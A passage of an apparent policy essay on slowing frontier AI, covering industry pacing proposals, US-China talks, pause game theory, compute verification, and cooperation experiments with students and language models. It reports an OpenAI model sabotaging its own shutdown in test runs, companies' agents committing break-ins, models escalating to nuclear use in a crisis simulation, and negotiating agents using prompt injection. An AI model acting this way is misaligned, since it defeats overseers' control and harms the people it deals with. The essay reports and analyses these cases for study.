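Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons. For instance, antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to slow product development.

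Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

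The governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

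### What the United States and China agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who think the United States could learn about China's progress and weak points from such talks, which also gives China a reason to be careful in them. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

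KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after he and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, but gave no details. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that neither country should start a major military operation without a human involved, and that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Neither government has promised to slow frontier AI development.

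### The delays and proposals of November

Anthropic went further by itself on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before doing so. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

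A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after further incidents, and it complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies were being as careful.

Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

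### A game between two developers

The basic difficulty in slowing AI development appears in a game with two developers, A and B, each of which can either pause for a year or race. The numbers are invented. Leadership in AI is worth 100 in total. If both developers make the same choice, each can expect 50. If only one races, it can expect 80 and the other can expect 20.

Racing also increases the chance of a catastrophe, which is 5 per cent if both developers pause, 15 per cent if one races and 25 per cent if both race. A catastrophe destroys the prize and subtracts a further 100 from each developer's payoff. A developer whose share of the prize is s therefore has an expected payoff of s(1 − p) − 100p, where p is the chance of catastrophe. For example, a developer that races alone has a share of 80, so its expected payoff is 80 × 0.85 − 15 = 53.

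| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 42.5, B 42.5 | A 2, B 53 |
| A races | A 53, B 2 | A 12.5, B 12.5 |

Both developers would be much better off if both paused than if both raced. But if B pauses, A gets 53 by racing and 42.5 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 12.5 by racing and 2 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race.

The outcome can change if each developer can see what the other is doing. Suppose both start by pausing, and if one begins to race, the other notices within two months and races too. A developer that cheats gets the benefit of racing alone for two months and the poor result of mutual racing for the other ten, which averages 19.25, compared with 42.5 if it had kept to the pause.

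Observation greatly reduces how much a developer loses if it tries to pause and its rival races. It doesn't guarantee a pause, because a developer that expects its rival to race from the start will still race. A developer that pauses first and finds its rival racing averages 10.75 instead of 12.5, a loss of 1.75. If its rival turns out to be willing to pause, it gains 23.25. With these numbers, pausing is worth trying if there is more than a 7 per cent chance that the rival will do the same.

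The result depends on how long a lead lasts. If a two-month head start secures the whole advantage of racing alone, noticing it after two months is too late.

### When a developer would stop alone

A developer may also fear its own system enough to pause regardless of what its rival does. In the game, this happens when the developer's loss from a catastrophe would exceed 205, about twice the value of the prize. If that loss would be 300 and the rival races, the developer expects to lose 28 by pausing and 37.5 by racing, so it pauses. Pausing is also the better choice if the rival pauses.

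A company cannot lose much more than it is worth, since other people would bear most of the damage. A loss of 300 would therefore have to include things its executives care about personally, such as their own lives.

The developer must also be able to prevent what it fears. In the example, one developer's pause cuts the risk from 25 to 15 per cent. If its rival would soon build an equally dangerous system anyway, pausing might cut the risk only to 24 per cent. The developer's loss from a catastrophe would then have to exceed 2,230 before it would stop alone. This is probably the best defence of Anthropic's decision in February, because a company with no lead may give up a great deal by pausing while barely reducing the risk.

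*The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, applies the idea of a shared fear to states. Britain and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but fought Nazi Germany together. MIRI concedes that AI is not an external enemy in the same way and that governments may not see the threat clearly enough.

### Which game the events fit

The events of 2026 mostly fit the game in which neither side can see what the other does. Anthropic made its pledge depend on its lead, OpenAI complained that it did not know its competitors' standards, and Google kept releasing models.

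But companies also paused alone, which the simple game does not predict. The summer pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own agents. Victims could sue the companies and governments could punish them, so each company had an interest in preventing more break-ins even if it cared little about a worldwide catastrophe. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says no incident caused it. The delay suggests that the company is willing to sacrifice something for safety, though only a little so far.

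Restraint may also hurt a company less than the game assumes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not punish the company. Amodei also says that job candidates often choose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that other companies copy a practice once they hear that it attracts candidates. In the game, losing employees lowers the payoff from racing.

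Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that four of the people caught up in the race describe AI as a huge and imminent risk. Getting four people to agree looks easier than getting almost two hundred governments to cut emissions. However, each of the four answers to investors, and a new competitor could enter the race after the existing ones agreed to slow down.

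### What inspectors can and cannot check

Some of the obstacles are technical, because a pause is useful only if researchers can make use of the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

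Researchers also don't know how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avert a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, they contributed far less, even if they wanted to cooperate. Research that reduces the uncertainty about when models become dangerous could therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

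Outside evaluators can already check much of what happens inside a company. For example, they could look through internal records to see whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in its research. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Such checks required no new inventions, so companies could have admitted evaluators years ago.

OpenAI also wants a shared measure of how capable models are, and favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. For scores to be comparable, companies would have to test their models on the same texts. Later training can also add skills that perplexity does not capture.

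Checking another country is much harder, and most proposals start with computer chips. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so it is difficult to hide completely. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check snapshots from randomly chosen chips against those records.

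If a secret run used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examined 300 of them would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time, but they would learn nothing about unregistered chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that together these could eventually work, but that engineers still have to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. IFP therefore wants the United States to fund test facilities and build one fully verifiable data centre.

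Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show exactly what a model can do. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run just under today's limit would, in two years, match one that needs eight times as much computing power today. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when it answers questions. Automated research might also consist of thousands of experiments, each too small to reach the limit.

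Like nuclear inspections, checks on AI development can expose secrets. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could expand its computing power in a crisis. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tests, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state.

The obstacle is therefore partly technical, particularly between states, but governments decide how much of the missing technology to fund. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to help lead the work on verification. It recommends giving the center at least $84 million a year, about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its initial public offering in November.

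### The case against restraint

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible. Michaela Dodge studies arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. China is behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

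They also think verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles openly and nobody stopped it, so even detecting a violation may not be enough. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. They think the resulting advantage could last five to ten years.

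In the game's terms, Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to pause alone and receive a payoff of 2. They are right that this is worse than racing. Their conclusion would largely follow if no one could monitor China. But a limit on the size of training runs does not require inspectors to judge every use of a model. An agreement could also let the United States resume as soon as it found a violation, without waiting for anyone to punish China.

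Their claim that China would gain from a general slowdown also depends on the rules. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up, because American companies would reach it first and have to wait. If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would last as long as before.

The article is weakest on the danger from a country's own AI systems. Dodge and Hochberg report that an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 test runs, and suggest that such systems are developing "a mind of their own". If that is true, building a more powerful system first is not clearly a victory. They never explain how moving as quickly as possible would help Americans control it.

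Some forms of restraint also don't require trusting China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be best. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, so slower progress in the United States would probably slow China too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

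It is less clear how much precaution the United States can take without falling behind. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most in the usual case, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead if China did not slow down. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research would use up all of it. To get that much time and stay ahead, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, for example with stricter chip controls, or persuade China to slow down too. Chip controls may make China less willing to agree. Daley acknowledges that leaders in Washington have little reason to offer China an agreement if they believe that a large lead would become permanent.

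## Whether more intelligent agents cooperate better

The argument from governance treats intelligence and cooperation as separate inputs. If more intelligent agents cooperated more, extra intelligence would also reduce some of the political obstacles, and the argument would be much weaker. Economists have tested whether more intelligent students cooperate more, and computer scientists have recently begun to run similar tests on language models.

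### One meeting or many

Most of the human experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game between two AI developers. Cooperating corresponds to pausing and defecting to racing, and neither player sees the other's choice in advance. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) uses a version in which each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other earns 12.

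A player who will never meet the other again therefore earns more by defecting, getting 50 points instead of 48 if the other cooperates and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. Greater intelligence makes this easier to see. Two very intelligent players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 25 each.

Now suppose that after each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until the other defects can each expect 192 points (4 × 48). A player who always defects against such a partner gets 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, or 125 on average. Defecting gains two points in the first round but loses 67 overall, and a player will notice that loss only by thinking ahead.

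Cooperation is still risky, because a player who opens with it loses 13 points if the partner defects every time. With 67 points to gain and 13 to lose, cooperating is worthwhile if there is more than a 16 per cent chance that the partner will reciprocate. If the chance of another round is only 50 per cent, the possible gain falls to 21 points, and the required chance of reciprocation rises to 38 per cent.

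Intelligent people can be generous even in a game played only once. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) had trainee truck drivers play a game in which one person sends money to another, who can send some back. According to Proto and colleagues' summary, those with higher IQ scores sent more. They also returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

### How students of different ability played

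Proto and colleagues gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test, then invited them back two days later to play games for about 45 minutes with others who had similar scores. Each game was with a new, anonymous partner. The students didn't know how the experimenters had sorted them, and of about 100 who were asked afterwards, only one or two guessed. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part and earned about £20 each.

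When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed around 40 per cent in the low-scoring groups.

The lower-scoring students don't seem to have been less willing to cooperate. In a questionnaire, Proto and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many said they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. But lower-scoring students more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points and usually ended profitable cooperation. In their last five games, about 44 per cent of them followed a strategy of always defecting. Against the same opponents, they would have earned 28 per cent more by cooperating with partners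 who cooperated back.

This looks like the kind of mistake that intelligence helps people avoid. In a version with no short-term gain from breaking an agreement, both groups cooperated equally well. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, both groups generally cooperated little, except in one unusual high-scoring session. More intelligent students cooperated more only when the game gave them a good enough reason to cooperate.

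When the groups were mixed, cooperation was about 14 per cent higher than in low-scoring sessions and not significantly lower than in high-scoring ones. Higher-scoring players answered defection with defection at least as reliably as the others, and Proto and his co-authors suggest that these players taught their partners that defecting would leave them worse off. Students who scored high on agreeableness were about 10 per cent more likely to cooperate at the start, but the difference faded as everyone gained experience.

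Experimenters cannot assign intelligence at random, so some other trait that goes with high scores may explain part of the gap. All the players attended the same selective university, so "low-scoring" means low relative to the other players.

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003, covering many more universities than the Warwick experiment. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their school's average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. This supports the same conclusion as the Warwick experiment, but it is weaker evidence because schools with high scores also tend to have richer students and differ in many other ways.

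Intelligence can also reduce cooperation when players know who has more of it. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's test scores, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. Higher-scoring players had less trust in lower-scoring partners. In another game, where players had to agree on which of them would get the better outcome, higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

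### Language models that reason and free-ride

Experiments on language models often use a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Four players each start with 100 points and can keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. If one player keeps the 100 points while the others contribute, that player ends up with 250 and the others with 150 each. Each player does best by keeping the points, but if all four do so, each ends up with only 100.

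Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a single round of this game 100 times with each of eight models. They compared "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that answer directly.

| Developer | Contributions in 100 trials, direct answer | Contributions in 100 trials, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
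| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason in steps before it chose. It contributed 96 per cent of the time without these steps but only 33 per cent with 15 steps. This is better evidence than the comparison between models that reasoning reduced contributions.

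Groups of four then played ten rounds. Groups made up only of GPT-4o agents contributed almost every time, while groups of only o1 agents contributed about 20 per cent of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. The more o1 agents a group contained, the less it earned in total.

The first-round instructions stated only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models began without the information that would give them a reason to cooperate. From the second round it was clear that the same group was playing again, but groups of o1 agents still failed to build cooperation.

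Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let the models punish and reward one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Before each round, each copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, it could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three of theirs.

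When people played a similar game in 2006, they contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average. Llama 3.3, a model without extended reasoning, contributed 18.7, and the three other such models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. o1-mini's explanations included the claim that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

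The results for o3-mini don't fit the title very well, though. Its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But at the high setting, its agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. They lost the difference by punishing one another, since each punishment destroys four tokens in total. The high setting had only one run, so this may be chance.

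The two studies show that reasoning often, but not always, makes a model less cooperative. Claude 3.7 still contributed in 93 of 100 trials when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. The values developers train into a model probably matter more than how long it reasons. The details of the game also matter, since DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72 per cent of its tokens in the game with sanctions.

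### Sharing a simulated lake

More capable models did better in GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of its three scenarios, five copies of a model fish in the same lake. The stock doubles each month but cannot grow beyond 100 tonnes. The agents can therefore take 50 tonnes (10 each) from a full lake, and it will be full again the next month. If they take much more, the fish run out.

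Only the largest and most powerful models kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents had to communicate to succeed.

Poor foresight may have been part of the trouble. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a remedy called universalization, which adds a reminder to each agent's instructions that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, there will be less next month. Piatti and his co-authors found that this helped agents make the resource last longer. The reminder points out a consequence that a more capable model might have worked out for itself, without giving the agents any new reason to care about the others.

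The results from GovSim and the public goods games conflict less than they seem to. GovSim's agents know they will share the lake again next month, much as the Warwick students knew they would probably play another round with the same partner. The agents can also discuss how much to take, which neither the students nor the models in the public goods games could do. GovSim compared stronger models with weaker ones, whereas Li and Shirado compared models that reasoned at length with models that didn't.

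All these models are now old, and most leading models today reason before they answer. Some newer work looks at institutions as well as individual choices. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, puts agents in a GovSim commons and examines whether they can change their own rules as the commons collapses.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

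In the games so far, agents are asked to share points or fish. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two fictional nuclear superpowers in a crisis. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was accidental.

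The models were often good at strategy. They worked out how opponents thought, and they built reputations and then exploited them. Claude mostly did what it announced while the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. But this skill did not lead to settlements. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

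Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its games against itself. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of these, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. After nuclear threats and attacks, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

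GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, using nuclear weapons in one of the six times it played, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them all eight times and won 75 per cent of its games against the others. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which players have less future cooperation to lose near the last round. But the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne says he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

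These figures do not measure how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a compromise that satisfied both sides did not count as a success. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect, and the instructions described one leader as inclined to take risks. The models also faced no real losses, such as a destroyed city or a lost election, so they may have played much as a person plays a board game.

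Payne himself says that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made one such comparison by giving language models and national security experts a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, in which models can negotiate as well as fight.

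Payne's simulation is better evidence of how models differ, and of how much one model changes with the situation, than of how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in reality. It is also a good reason not to assume that a model that shares generously in one game will be conciliatory in another. Claude 3.7 was the most cooperative of the reasoning models in Li and Shirado's game, and a later Claude model used nuclear weapons most often in Payne's.

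### From students and chatbots to states

Experiments on people and on models both suggest that intelligence helps agents find and keep a good arrangement when they will meet again, can see what the others did and stand to gain from cooperating. Intelligence does not by itself make them want to cooperate. The argument from governance therefore overstates the separation between intelligence and cooperation, though it is correct that more intelligence may change little when the incentives are bad.

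This result applies only loosely to states. The Warwick students had equal power, could trust the experimenter to pay them and could see every payoff, whereas governments have to guess what their rivals want and are hiding. The game left only one of Fearon's obstacles to a bargain, the commitment problem, and repeated play largely solved it.

The students also played many games before a gap appeared between the groups, and a bad decision cost them a few pence. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, had only a handful of serious nuclear crises in forty years.

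Intelligence helped students avoid the mistake of giving up a profitable arrangement for a small immediate gain. Governments sometimes make this mistake, for instance just before an election, and better advice might help. But officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have large staffs to think through the consequences of ending an arms treaty. When they reject limits anyway, the reason is more likely to be conflicting interests or distrust than a failure to foresee that the other side will respond.

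Results on chatbots carry over even less well to human governments, since small changes in the instructions can change what a model does. These results matter more directly for AI agents that might one day bargain on a government's behalf. Such agents would pursue the goals they were given, so if a government wanted to win, a more capable agent would probably be better at winning.

Unequal access to AI could also cause trouble. In mixed groups at Warwick, the stronger players raised everyone's cooperation, but nobody knew who they were. When players knew, the stronger ones trusted the weaker ones less. A government that believes its AI gives it a large advantage might likewise trust its rivals less. If it expects a permanent lead, the case Daley raises, it is close to playing a one-shot game, because its rivals may never get a chance to retaliate.

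## AI tools meant to help people and states cooperate

If governance is the bottleneck, one response is to use AI to produce more of it. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue for this in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want people who worry about existential risk to build certain AI tools early instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Some of these tools would help people understand the world, for instance through better forecasts. Others would help them coordinate, such as by negotiating deals or verifying treaties. A third group would address single hazards and includes software that screens DNA orders.

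Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will eventually build most useful tools anyway. They think outsiders could speed up a profitable tool by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Even a small speed-up could matter, because a way to verify a ban on a weapon is much more useful if it exists before the weapon does. Anyone can start building a tool without permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology may require consensus. They suggest that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

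Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six designs, ranging from software that helps a group reach a decision to AI auditors that monitor secret sites. By "defense-favoured", Forethought means that it wants to speed up only the versions that would prevent more harm than they cause, though it is not yet sure which versions those are.

### The Habermas Machine

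Of these tools, AI mediators have the most evidence. Google DeepMind built one called the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

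The participants usually worked in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings as if they were ranked ballots. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves, privately criticised the winning statement, and received revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

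Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. They prefer rankings to scores because a participant could sway a score-based system by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and competed with the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but professional mediators might have done better.

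The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their agreement did not change, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase. But opinions converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator won. Much of the effect may therefore come from consulting people privately and then drafting a joint text, and the machine's main advantage is that it does this in seconds.

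Its statements also reflected minority opinions. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

The effect of AI mediation varied by topic. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change. Disputes between governments over oil or warheads are probably more like Brexit, since each side has held its position for years and knows what it stands to lose. The participants also gave up nothing by agreeing, because no policy depended on their answers. This kind of mediation can remove misunderstandings, but it has not been shown to settle clashes of interest.

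Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. Palomo Hernández examines the norms and values the designers built into the machine. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* explains that Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect participants trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, although its designers had chosen how to train the models and count the rankings. Tessler and his co-authors reply that a statement can record a disagreement fairly, and that anyone can inspect the counting rule and change it, for example to give minorities more weight.

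*Habermolt* (2026) raises the more practical problem that, although an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, each participant must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which requires those people to trust their representatives.

### Mediating a quarrel

An angry dispute is a harder test for an AI mediator than a polite exchange of opinions. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a language model as the buyer. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

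On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators made no significant difference. The AI also proposed trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. Fewer disputes ended without a deal with an AI mediator (47 per cent) than with a human mediator (58 per cent) or none (54 per cent), but the study was so small that these differences could easily be chance.

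For the hazards in earlier sections, failure to reach any deal usually matters most, and the AI mediator did not clearly reduce such failures. A larger study might find a reduction, and a professional human mediator would be a fairer comparison.

### Searching for a deal nobody has found

Sometimes a good bargain exists but nobody has found it. Vaintrob explained in a podcast interview that negotiators often restrict the number of parties because each new proposal takes so much work. She imagines each party having an AI delegate that represents its preferences. The delegates could assess a huge number of proposals and present the most promising for people to accept or reject. They could also handle more issues at once, which would create more chances to trade one concession for another. A bargain between Washington, Moscow and Beijing that covered both warheads and missile defence would be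 a good candidate for such a search.

Delegates might also tell a neutral AI mediator things that their governments would never tell each other. But a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite limits how much this can help. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows the other's figure. A sale could benefit both whenever the buyer's figure is higher, but the seller has a reason to overstate their figure and the buyer has a reason to understate theirs.

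If nobody subsidises the sale or forces either side to take part, even the best possible procedure completes the sale only when the buyer's figure is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It misses about 44 per cent of the sales that would have helped both sides, but those would have produced the smallest gains, so it still captures about 84 per cent of the total possible gain.

A more intelligent mediator cannot overcome this limit as long as the parties can hide what they want. It could do better by reading their internal documents, but it would need their permission. Forethought acknowledges such theorems and hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps the liar, or in which people find it hard to tell when it would.

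### What AI negotiators have done so far

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran the largest test. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another about 120,000 times. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

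Agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached more deals but claimed less in them than dominant agents did. A government that badly needs an agreement should therefore want a warm agent, while one that can do without an agreement may prefer a tougher agent. Some participants also used prompt injection, in which an agent slips instructions for the other side's model into its messages. Vaccaro and colleagues found that established negotiation theory could not fully explain why such tactics were effective. States would have much stronger reasons than hobbyists to try them.

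In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents also bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 for 69 people, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that Anthropic ran four parallel markets, two of which mixed a stronger and a weaker model.

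In the mixed markets, the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a considerable advantage when the average deal was worth a little over $20. The people with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. If poorer countries had to negotiate a treaty using weaker agents, they might also do worse without knowing it.

Other experiments give mixed results on how much capability helps. In *PieArena* (2026), a model that bargained with people over $200,000 took about 60 per cent of it. In a hiring scenario, the people scored higher on average, but the gap is uncertain because there were only 40 cases. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had an expected profit of $2,782 as a buyer, compared with $2,059 for the far more capable GPT-5.2, although about 12 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's deals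 were irrational and 15 per cent of its negotiations failed. GPT-5.2 tended to produce balanced deals, which would be good for cooperation, but a developer could presumably train it to be greedier.

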